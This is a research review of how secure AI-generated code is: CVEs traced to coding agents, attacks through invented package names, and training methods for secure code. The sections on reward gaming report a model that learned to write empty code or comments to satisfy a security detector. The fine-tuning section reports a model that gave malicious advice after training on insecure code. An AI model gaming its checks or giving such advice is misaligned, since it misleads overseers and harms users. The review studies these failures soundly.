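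AI tools can also introduce weaknesses when they make security-related changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 new Semgrep alerts in 675 such pull requests. The most common type was for slow regular expressions, which Santos de Moura and colleagues also found in code from several of the newest models.

### Tracing CVEs back to AI tools

Most scanner alerts never become public vulnerabilities. The *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, instead starts with published vulnerabilities and looks for those that AI-written code introduced.

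The Radar first looks for the change that repaired the flaw, since the repaired lines show where the mistake was. Git, the system most projects use to store their history, records which commit last changed each line, so the Radar can trace those lines back to the commit that probably introduced the flaw. AppSec Labs' *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours* explains that the Radar then checks that commit for more than 15 signs of AI tools, such as a bot's email address, a characteristic message or a line naming the tool as co-author. The Radar's recent entries list GPT-5.4 as the model that verified the result.

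The lab had confirmed 74 cases when it spoke to reporters in the spring of 2026. Its own page, which covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, lists 78, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

The Radar cannot detect every vulnerability that AI causes, so its count of 78 out of 46,831 scanned advisories does not show that AI causes 0.2% of vulnerabilities. It needs a fix to link a flaw to a commit, and it had one for only 24% of the advisories. Even with a fix, it can identify AI-written code only if the AI tool left a trace.

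Tools differ greatly in whether they identify themselves in the code's history. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as co-author, and an agent such as Devin can submit work from its own account. When a programmer accepts a suggestion in an editor or copies code from a chatbot, the commit usually carries only the programmer's name. Of the ten newest entries on the Radar's page, eight name Claude Code and two name Devin, which reflects which tools sign their work more than which tools write the most vulnerable code.

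Datasets of AI-written code have the same problem. *LLMVul* (2026), which collects C and C++ functions from GitHub, searches commit messages for signs of AI use with up to 47 text patterns. It gives the most weight to tags that a tool adds automatically and less to remarks that developers choose to write, such as "generated with ChatGPT", but anyone can delete either kind.

Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the 74 cases were a lower bound and the real number was probably 5 to 10 times higher, which would be 370 to 740. Zhao based the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people control through chat apps. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and seemed to be largely vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI use were gone.

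If AI had written the faulty code in all 300 cases, the true number for OpenClaw would be about 15 times the confirmed one. Nobody has established that AI wrote all of it, and other projects may keep more traces of AI use or use much less AI. The estimate is an informed guess that depends heavily on a few unusual projects. Five of the ten newest entries on the Radar's page concern OpenClaw.

A simple trace could also wrongly attribute a person's code to an agent that only reformatted it, because Git may record the agent's commit as the latest change. The lab warns that its results may contain errors or omissions.

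The monthly increase is equally hard to interpret. More AI-written code was in use by March, but researchers may also have been examining popular new projects more closely, and more developers may have been using tools that sign their commits. CVE records can also be false. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54. False records probably affect the Radar less than a simple count of CVEs, because an invented flaw normally has no real fix to trace.

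### Flaws in AI-built applications

Two of the OpenClaw entries show how code with such a flaw can pass a functional test. OpenClaw keeps a list of people who may give it commands. For the chat app Feishu, it accepted a match on display name, which users can change, so an attacker could take the name of somebody on the list (CVE-2026-32021). For Synology Chat, an empty list let everybody in instead of nobody (CVE-2026-31998). A test with an authorised user would have passed in both cases. The Radar links both flaws to Claude Code.

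The same tool contributed to a more direct failure in MyTube, another open-source application. Visitors who had not logged in could register a passkey, a credential that replaces a password, and use it to become administrators (CVE-2026-33890). A CVE record describes a possible attack and is not evidence that one occurred.

The best-known incident involved Claude Code itself. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of its public package contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to the original code. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), anyone who downloaded the package could read about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of Anthropic's source code.

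*VibeGuard* treats this exposure as a direct example of a vibe-coded product failing, because Claude Code's lead developer had said that Claude Code wrote all of their contributions. The exposure is well documented, but the developer's statement doesn't establish whether a person or a model left the file in the package. The case does show a limit of the benchmarks, which would not detect an extra file shipped alongside the program.

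### Invented package names

Programs rely heavily on packages, existing software that programmers download from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Normally the installation fails and the user loses a few minutes. But public registries let almost anyone publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note which invented names recur, and register one of them.

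The next user who receives that recommendation will be able to install the package. Installing a package can run its code immediately with the user's permissions, so the attacker may be able to steal passwords before the user's program has started. If the package also does what its name suggests, functional tests will pass.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the security researcher Lanyado found assistants recommending packages that did not exist, and that developers installed such packages once somebody had registered the names. The finding does not show how often attackers register such names. Coding agents may increase the danger because they can install packages without a person there to question an unfamiliar name.

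These attacks would be easy to miss in most of the studies above. A scanner that checks only the generated program may detect no flaw in it. The Radar covers mistakes that a project later repaired, but in these attacks the package is malicious by design.

### Flaws per line, per project and in total

People often use these studies to answer whether AI is making software less secure, but the studies measure different things. The quantities are related as follows:

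total flaws = flaws per line × lines per project × number of projects

The first two factors together give the number of flaws per project. Each factor can change independently, so code can become safer by one measure and more dangerous by another.

In Cotroneo and colleagues' Python results, the gap between AI and human code depends heavily on how alerts are counted. Qwen's code had 3.8 times as many alerts per line as human code, but only 1.3 times as many per function, because its functions were about a third as long. The share of functions with at least one alert was almost the same. The per-function figures matter more than the per-line figure to a programmer who needs one function and will use whichever version is available.

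In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, students with an AI assistant produced 56% more severe flaws in total than a control group of the same size (451 versus 290), almost entirely because they finished more of the work. They wrote 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 in the control group, but had only 6% more severe flaws per function (2.21 versus 2.09). Similarly, Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs in Mousavi and colleagues' trial from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure. Anyone who has to protect the resulting software therefore faces twice as many vulnerable programs, although it would be odd to count this against Copilot in a comparison of code quality, since an unfinished program has no users to endanger.

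By the same arithmetic, if better models halved the number of flaws per line while developers published three times as much code, total flaws would rise by half. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. If that code keeps its higher rate of alerts, the average rate will also rise, even if no tool gets worse.

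A count of CVEs also gives every flaw the same weight, and neither it nor a rate of flaws per line of code measures how many people a flaw exposes. A flaw in a weekend project that nobody else runs counts as much as one in the encryption library wolfSSL, which is on the Radar's list because of a flaw linked to Devin. Exploiting the wolfSSL flaw requires physical access to the device, so a flaw in a less important program that anyone can reach over the internet could be more urgent.

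These figures also do not account for repairs. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot introduced a command injection risk into hysteria2, an open-source project, and a later commit written with Copilot's help removed it. A study that counts only new flaws would include the first change but not the second. The number of flaws in use at any time depends on how quickly people and their tools find and fix them, as well as how many they add.

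## Training data and preference data

Several of the researchers cited so far suspect that different companies' models share flaws because the models learned to program from public code, much of which is insecure. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can seldom test this directly. But outsiders can check whether models can recognize the flaws in the code they write, and can retrain small open-weight models on better examples to see what changes.

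### Insecure habits in public code

A model trained to predict text learns roughly how often each continuation follows similar text. Suppose 60% of logging functions in public code write the message unchanged, which is insecure, and 40% remove the line breaks first. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would write the insecure version 60% of the time.

Real models can exaggerate such a habit, because developers often make them favour likely continuations by setting the temperature, *T*, below 1. The model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, shares of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation, so a slight majority in the training data can become a flaw in every program. Log injection could therefore be almost universal in models' output even if it is less common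 in public code.

A direct test would be to compare how often public code and a model's output omit a protection they need. A stronger test would be to train two models on data that differed only in how often the code omitted such protections. Nobody seems to have published either test for a leading model.

Researchers usually argue from the output back to the data instead. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had seven models write programs for 500 security-sensitive prompts and reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 results. The rate was highest for integer arithmetic (87%) and memory allocation (67%). All seven models produced lines like this one in C, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each:

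```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the computer calculates the size with 32-bit numbers, any result of 2³² or more wraps round to a smaller number. For *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the size should be 4*n* = 2³² + 4 bytes, but it becomes 4. The program then reserves room for one number and may try to write about a billion. A careful programmer prevents this by checking *n* before the multiplication.

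Blain and Noiseux write that C code on the internet "overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards" and that the models have learned this pattern. They may well be right, but they did not examine any public code. Their evidence is that all the models make the same mistake and that instructions hardly change it.

Cotroneo and colleagues' scan, described in the previous section, flagged 5.6% of human-written Python functions in popular projects. But most functions need no special protection, so this figure doesn't show how often programmers leave out protection where it matters. Code in popular projects is also probably written more carefully than public code as a whole.

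He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched GitHub for repaired vulnerabilities to use as training examples. They kept 465 from 145 million commits, according to *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024). *ProSec* attributes the scarcity to programmers avoiding most insecure practices before they commit their code, which is nearly the opposite of the usual argument. The number is weak evidence for either view, because the search kept only commits that looked like security fixes and that CodeQL could confirm. It would miss any flaw that nobody repaired.

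Xu and colleagues also found that only about 0.7% of the tasks in an ordinary set of programming instructions for fine-tuning could trigger a recognised weakness. If companies' own data is similar, fine-tuning includes very few examples where security matters, and a habit from pre-training could survive because nothing in the later data corrects it.

The effect of library defaults, described earlier, is also compatible with imitation, since a model that copies common usage will copy whichever call is usual in each language. The training-data explanation therefore has a plausible mechanism, but little direct measurement supports it. It also leaves open whether models write these flaws because they lack the knowledge to avoid them.

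### Flaws that models recognise but still write

Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs in which their software had proved a flaw, returned each to the model that had written it, and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. But when the researchers told five models before they wrote code to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, the number of vulnerable programs fell only from 162 to 152 out of 250, or by 4 percentage points. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and GPT-4o by 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change, and Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse.

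The review result is limited evidence that models know about the flaws, because every program in the review was flawed and a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, also published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, checked two model judges by hand and found that both flagged most secure code. Of 21 programs the researchers considered secure, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 18 and Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 21. The same Llama model flagged 14 of its 17 flawed programs in Blain and Noiseux's review, which therefore may not show that it recognized the flaws.

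The results also call for caution because Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and found the flaws with their own software, COBALT. It uses a solver to search for input values that make a formula true, so it can prove that some value of *n* causes an overflow. It does not prove that an attacker can choose *n*. The overflow formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where the value in the example causes no overflow. The researchers did trigger six of seven selected flaws in test programs they built for the purpose.

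*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) gives models a forced choice, which avoids the problem of models that flag everything. It uses pairs of functions from real projects, one from before a security fix and one from after. In one pair, the repaired function checks that an address exists before copying it, and the older one doesn't. The two versions appear in random order, and the model has to answer A or B. The researchers tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C and C++ and 500 in Java, asking either for the better version, without mentioning security, or for the more secure one.

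| Share of repaired versions chosen (C and C++) | Security not mentioned | Security mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 48.0% | 54.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 75.6% | 77.7% |

The best models score well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they clearly prefer repaired code even when nobody mentions security. Some may have seen the fixes in training, and a model could also score well by choosing whichever version contains an extra check. Even that simple preference would prevent many of the flaws in this report if models applied it while writing code. GPT-5.4 chose the repaired version in 87% of the C and C++ pairs, but about 70% of its working solutions failed the security tests on SusVibes, the benchmark of features that people once wrote insecurely.

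A difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. In a TOSSS pair, the missing check is visible because the other version contains it, whereas a model writing a function from scratch has to supply the check unprompted.

Models also misjudge their own programs when they have no alternative to compare them with. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) collected 36,000 programs from three models and, after each program, asked the model to estimate the probability that its code was secure. If a model is well calibrated, its average estimate should match the share of its programs that are secure. GPT-4o-mini's results imply an average estimate of about 60%, but only 12% to 15% of its programs counted as secure. The corresponding figures were about 40% and 16% to 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 47% and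 5% to 7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Part of this overconfidence comes from how the study was scored. The researchers asked each model to assume that its program worked, but then counted every broken program as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error fell from 46 to 29 percentage points and Gemini's from 25 to 15, though the models still overrated their code. The paper also gives two different values for how often GPT-4o-mini was at least 80% confident in insecure code, 33.9% and 16.9%.

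Recognising a flaw is also easier than removing it. Siddiq and colleagues returned programs with low security estimates to the models up to three times and told them to fix any vulnerabilities while keeping the program working. At most 2.4% became secure. The models never succeeded when the repair required replacing an unsafe function, such as Python's `pickle`, which can run hidden code when it loads a file. They kept the function and added superficial checks around it. When explicitly allowed to replace it, GPT-4o-mini removed the flaw in 35% of cases, but only 4.6% of its repairs also passed the functional tests. Some of these failures are due to the tests, because replacing `pickle` changes the format of the saved data.

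Xu and colleagues had more success because they told the model which flaw its program contained. They report that models could then repair insecure code they had written from the original request. They do not say how often this worked, because they generated several repairs for each program and kept those that a static analyser accepted.

Together, these results suggest that the models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it when writing code. A general reminder about security doesn't reliably help, because the model still has to work out which of many possible flaws applies. Later trials of security prompts have had mixed results. Fine-tuning might help by giving the model more practice at using this knowledge as it writes code.

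### Fine-tuning on vulnerable and repaired code

He and colleagues used the repaired vulnerabilities they had found on GitHub for a method called SafeCoder. Each training example has an instruction, a secure program and an insecure one, and the two programs are the same except where security is concerned. One example asks for a function that generates a key for RSA, a common encryption method in which short keys are easier to break:

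```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # insecure
```

SafeCoder compares the two programs and sets a marker *m*ₜ to 1 for each token that differs and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

loss on the secure program = −Σ *m*ₜ log *P*(*o*ₜ)

loss on the insecure program = −Σ *m*ₜ log(1 − *P*(*o*ₜ))

Here *P*(*o*ₜ) is the probability the model assigns to token *o*ₜ given the instruction and the preceding code. The first loss falls as "2048" becomes more likely, and the second falls as "1024" becomes less likely. The second loss is about 2.3 when "1024" has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.1. Only tokens that differ between the two programs affect the losses, and on average these make up about 9% of a program's tokens.

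To preserve the model's other abilities, He and colleagues mixed these examples with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary instructions. They also repeated examples of rare weaknesses. Across six models and 60 test scenarios, the share of programs rated secure rose from about 60% to about 90%, and scores on general tests hardly changed.

He and colleagues trained the same models with and without the security examples, which is close to the experiment that would best separate ability from incentives. A few hundred examples could hardly have taught a model secure programming from scratch, so the model probably already had most of the knowledge and the examples changed how readily it used that knowledge. However, He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the training examples and to grade the results, so the models may partly have learned to pass CodeQL's checks.

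Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it misbehave outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers that did not warn the user. The resulting model misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave people. Similar training did not have this effect when the requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself. All the answers in the harmful dataset were insecure, so the experiment does not show what a small share of careless code does in ordinary training data.

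### Why preference training struggles with small differences

Pairs of secure and insecure programs look ideal for preference training. One popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on such pairs. For a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, it minimises:

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

In this formula, π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls the strength of the effect. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the probability of the better answer rises relative to that of the worse one, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely.

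Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give an example with three possible answers, of which the training data compares only two:

| Answer | Before training | One ideal result of DPO | Ideal result of supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Worse | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Not in the data | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

DPO's objective is fully met in this example because the model never gives the worse answer. But the model now gives the better answer less often than before and the third answer more often, and nobody has checked the third answer, which could contain another flaw. Supervised fine-tuning instead raises the probability of the better answer. Yin and colleagues found that DPO also lowered the probability of both the better and worse answers in real training on programming tasks.

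They then compared the methods on 3,145 pairs of secure and insecure programs, using six models with up to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the share of secure answers on a security benchmark.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
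| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning added 12.8 to 16.6 percentage points, while DPO alone added 0.6 to 3.5. Using DPO after supervised fine-tuning changed the result by less than one point in either direction. The programs used for training were solutions to programming contest problems, which rarely involve security, so the researchers inserted the flaws artificially. The scores do not measure whether the secure programs worked.

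*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) offers another reason why ordinary preference training does so little for code security. The better and worse answers in preference data usually differ throughout, as two summaries of an article do, but a secure program may differ from an insecure one in only a handful of tokens. Ordinary methods score the whole program, so changes to the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens obscure the few that affect security.

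Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) combines SafeCoder's markers with preference training. It builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of two answers, but counts only the tokens that differ between them. Training this way alone made the models worse at programming. They sometimes produced incoherent code or code that could not run, which a static analyser may classify as secure. LPO therefore adds ordinary supervised training on the remaining tokens of the secure program.

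The training data came from GPT-4o, which wrote about 10,000 pairs of Python programs based on a list of 534 known security issues. In 37.4% of the pairs, static analysers still found a problem in the program that was supposed to be secure. One round of corrections reduced this to 12.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the programs became needlessly complicated and a model trained on them did worse.

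The table shows results for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The security column gives the share of programs in which CodeQL or Bandit found an issue, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt in a separate programming test.

| Training | Programs with a security issue | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised | 31.6% | 38.2% |
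| Supervised, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Supervised, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| The same without the added supervised term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, ordinary preference training added nothing to supervised fine-tuning. Restricting it to the tokens that differ, as LPO does, had a large effect. But LPO did not always preserve programming ability so well. Mistral 7B solved 37.1% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 28.7% after LPO. CodeQL and Bandit also provided the feedback for correcting the training data, so a model could have learned to avoid their alerts without its code becoming as secure as the results suggest.

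Xu and colleagues had better results with ordinary preference training, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters too. Their method, ProSec, uses a separate model to rewrite ordinary programming tasks to make a particular weakness more likely. The rewritten tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary ones. ProSec then collects the target model's own insecure answers and its own repairs, and uses SimPO to train that model to prefer the repairs.

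| Share of vulnerable code | Phi-3-mini | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| Preference training on SafeCoder's pairs | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Preference training on ProSec's pairs | 33.5% | 26.0% |

ProSec's dataset is about seven times as large as SafeCoder's, but size does not explain the whole difference. In a smaller test, Phi-3-mini wrote vulnerable code 40.8% of the time before training, 33.1% after training on SafeCoder's pairs and 28.9% after training on an equally small sample of ProSec's.

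Models trained this way can also learn to add protections everywhere, even where they aren't needed. For instance, a function that neutralises text for a web page would garble text that a program only prints on the screen. ProSec therefore includes a second set of pairs in which the task is harmless and the ordinary answer is better. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of these pairs, the vulnerable share fell to 5.9%, but the model solved only 15.3% of ordinary programming problems, compared with 42.8% before training. When they kept seven tenths, the vulnerable share was 25.6% and the model solved 45.1% of the problems, so a company choosing between the two models on security alone would pick the one that solved far fewer problems.

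### Whether raters notice insecure code

All these experiments used pairs that researchers had built to teach security. Companies' ordinary preference data comes from people or models who compare answers for overall quality, and there is very little public evidence on whether these raters notice insecure code. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a company's human raters, given two working programs, one with a vulnerability, choose the safe one. Companies also don't usually publish such a test of the reward models they train on the raters' choices.

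Even an occasional preference for secure code would have some effect. Reward models are commonly built on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If raters choose the secure version in 75% of otherwise identical pairs, its best-fitting reward is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If they choose it in 50%, the difference is zero and the reward model does not penalize the flaw. If the extra line annoys raters and they choose the secure version in only 40% of pairs, the insecure version gets the higher reward.

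Indirect evidence suggests that people are poor at judging whether code is secure. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, most professional developers did not recognise that their own solutions were insecure, and Lunghi and colleagues' two experts disagreed on a third of the programs they reviewed. But raters usually compare two programs, which is easier than judging one, and a company can give them instructions, tools or security training.

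TOSSS comes closest to directly testing models as raters. The best models chose the repaired version in nearly 90% of the pairs, so they could supply a useful signal, but Mistral Large did no better than chance without a reminder. The signal would probably be weaker in practice. The two functions in a TOSSS pair are almost the same apart from the repair, while two answers to a real request differ in many ways, and a rater may prefer the insecure one because it is shorter or more clearly explained.

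Developers can also train a reward model to assess code security. Xu and colleagues mention CodeFavor, a model built to predict whether code follows secure practices. Its existence does not show whether any company uses such a model to score answers during reinforcement learning.

### Independent re-tests

SafeCoder's improvement from about 60% to 90% looks much smaller in independent tests that require each program to be both secure and working. Dai and colleagues re-tested SafeCoder and three other methods on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks. Most of the methods reduced the share of programs that passed the functional tests and had no alerts from three static analysers. For example, PromSec rewrites the prompt rather than retraining the model. With GPT-3.5 on one set of tasks, it raised the security score from every analyser, but the share of programs that were both secure and working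 fell from 32% to 24%.

Dai and colleagues then compared insecure but working programs by DeepSeek-Coder with SafeCoder's versions. In 20 cases, SafeCoder's version had no alerts but no longer worked. In 12 of these, the model had left out the vulnerable code, and in another five, the analysers had missed a vulnerability that was still there.

The choice of analyser also affects how effective the training appears. For a Qwen model trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and a third tool, Bearer, 65%. The 99% is weak evidence that the training worked, because CodeQL gave the untrained model almost the same score.

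*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* supports the same conclusion, though it promotes a competing method. It counted every issue that CodeQL or Bandit reported, not just the one each task targeted. By this count, SafeCoder reduced StarCoder2's share of insecure programs only from 56.3% to 49.8% on one benchmark and raised it from 65.8% to 68.6% on another.

Tessa and colleagues, whose re-test found that many supposedly secure programs did not work, also changed the wording of the prompts. When they reversed the security advice in a prompt's comments, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", SafeCoder's security score fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. A drop is expected when the prompt contains a request for insecure code, but the score also fell by 2.7 points when they rewrote the comments as a beginner's questions, which contained no request for less security.

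Their estimate of how often SafeCoder's programs were both secure and working is less reliable. It is 3.0% when they used only executable tests but 10.2% when three other judges also had to agree, even though adding requirements cannot raise a pass rate. They also did not run the untrained models on these tasks, so even a correct figure would not show whether SafeCoder helped or harmed the models.

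Neither re-test covered ProSec or LPO. Their evaluations used static analysis on one set of tasks and functional tests on another, the same arrangement that had made SafeCoder's gains look larger. Their reported gains could also shrink if someone attacked the programs and checked that those same programs worked.

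## Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the programs a model writes, whereas preference training requires pairs of programs with the better one already labeled. If the score comes only from functional tests, a working program receives the full score whether or not it contains a vulnerability. The effect on security depends on what else the model might have written and how that would have scored.

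### What a functional reward leaves unchanged

Suppose a model asked for a log function writes a working but insecure version 45% of the time, a working and secure version 15% of the time, and a broken program the other 40%. The reward is 1 for passing the functional tests and 0 for failing them. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the ideal result of training is then:

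π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp( *r*(*y*) / β )

As in the formula for DPO, π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and after training. The reward for program *y* is *r*(*y*), and β is the strength of the penalty. Both working versions earn 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the broken programs almost disappear, the insecure version rises to about 75% of the output and the secure one to about 25%.

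Three quarters of the working programs are insecure both before and after training, so training has favoured neither secure nor insecure code. But the model now writes more working programs of both kinds, so the functionality-security gap has widened from 0.45 to 0.75.

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), four open-weight models wrote programs for CWEval, and 29.2% of those that passed its functional tests failed its security tests. A reward based only on the functional tests would have given these insecure programs a perfect score.

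### Whether functional rewards make code less secure

A stronger claim is that training on functional tests makes a model's working programs less secure than before. This would require insecure versions to receive more reward on average than secure ones, which could happen if security makes a program harder to get right or if a test penalises the protection. For example, if one of ten tests requires the log function to keep a line break, the repaired function passes nine tests and the insecure one passes all ten, so training favours the insecure version.

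The best direct evidence comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with several rewards, one of which used only functional tests, and scanned the resulting code with a static detector they had built. The outcome for the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, depended heavily on the tasks.

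On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks that invite SQL injection, the untrained model solved 55 of 85 held-out tasks, and 50 of those solutions had no alert. After training on functional tests, it solved 74, but only 3 of those solutions had no alert. On SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 types of weakness, training raised the number of working programs from 49 to 128 out of 164, and the number of those without an alert from 18 to 47. The share of working programs without an alert therefore stayed at 37%, as the formula predicts. The smaller models did worse on SecCodePLT+. For the model with 3 billion parameters, this share fell from 39% to 27%.

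A plausible reason for the collapse on SafeSQL is that pasting values into a query is the easiest way to build one that returns the right rows. The detector tends to flag too much, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the collapse because the detector passed nearly all of the same model's working programs before training.

Something similar can happen without training when an agent revises its code to pass tests. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote software that handles web requests. Attacks on the software succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no tests and 42% of the time when it did, even though the code written with tests passed all its functional tests. Repairs made to pass the tests could introduce a new weakness in the code that rewrites request headers.

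Rewards for functional correctness therefore do not systematically encourage secure code, and on some tasks they seriously harm security. How often this happens in the training of leading models is unknown.

### Adding a score for security

The natural remedy is to score security as well. Yao and colleagues' method, REAL, and several later ones use a weighted average of two scores:

*r* = (1 − λ) · *r*_func + λ · *r*_sec

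Here *r*_func is the share of functional tests that the program passes. The security score *r*_sec is 1 if a detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one, and λ sets how much security counts. With λ = 0.5, three log functions would score as follows:

| Log function | *r*_func | *r*_sec | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes both line-break characters | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Writes the message unchanged, and the detector flags it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
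| Removes only one of the two characters, and the detector misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first function now earns a higher reward than the second, but the third earns the same reward as the first. If the third is easier for the model to write, training will reinforce that version instead of the secure one.

The security score also cannot stand alone. An empty program has no flaws, so it earns 0.5 in this scheme, the same as a working program with a detected flaw, and with λ = 1 it would earn full marks. When Yao and colleagues used only the detector's score in an early experiment, their model learned to write empty code or comments. Their later results on SecCodePLT+ show what each part of the reward contributes for the 7-billion-parameter model:

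| Reward used in training | Works | No alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Functional tests | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Detector | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Functional tests and detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

The combined reward reduced functionality only slightly and more than doubled the share of programs that met both standards. Supervised fine-tuning on secure solutions reached a lower share, 46.3%. On SafeSQL, the combined reward brought the share to 85.9%.

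However, the detector that supplied the reward was also used to evaluate the results. This undermines Yao and colleagues' conclusion that program analysis makes a better reward than the benchmark's own security tests. They based it on the finding that only 31.7% of programs met both standards when those tests replaced the detector's score as the reward, but only the other model had been trained to satisfy the detector used to evaluate both.

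### Training without functional tests

Writing functional tests for thousands of new tasks takes a lot of work. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, a method that does not use them. Its security score comes from a reward model, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on known vulnerable and repaired code. Given the weakness to look for, the reward model flags 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but about four in ten of the programs it flags are not vulnerable.

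Instead of using functional tests, SecCoderX compares each new program with one that the original model wrote for the same task. A program gets 1 point for correct formatting and 2 points if the reward model classifies it as secure. It gets another point if its length is 70% to 150% of the original program's, and loses 2 points if it is less than half as long. A final term is the product of the security score, the length score, and one plus the program's structural similarity to the original, which ranges from 0 to 1.

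The last term prevents the empty program from scoring well. A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 points. A flagged program of normal length earns 2 because its security score is zero. An empty but correctly formatted answer earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3.

The method raised a combined measure of security and function by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points for three models, or about 10% of each model's original score. The results were less impressive on CWEval, which runs every program. The measure rose there by 3.9 points for one Qwen model and 1.4 for another, but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama. The other benchmark had no functional tests, so a language model judged whether its programs worked.

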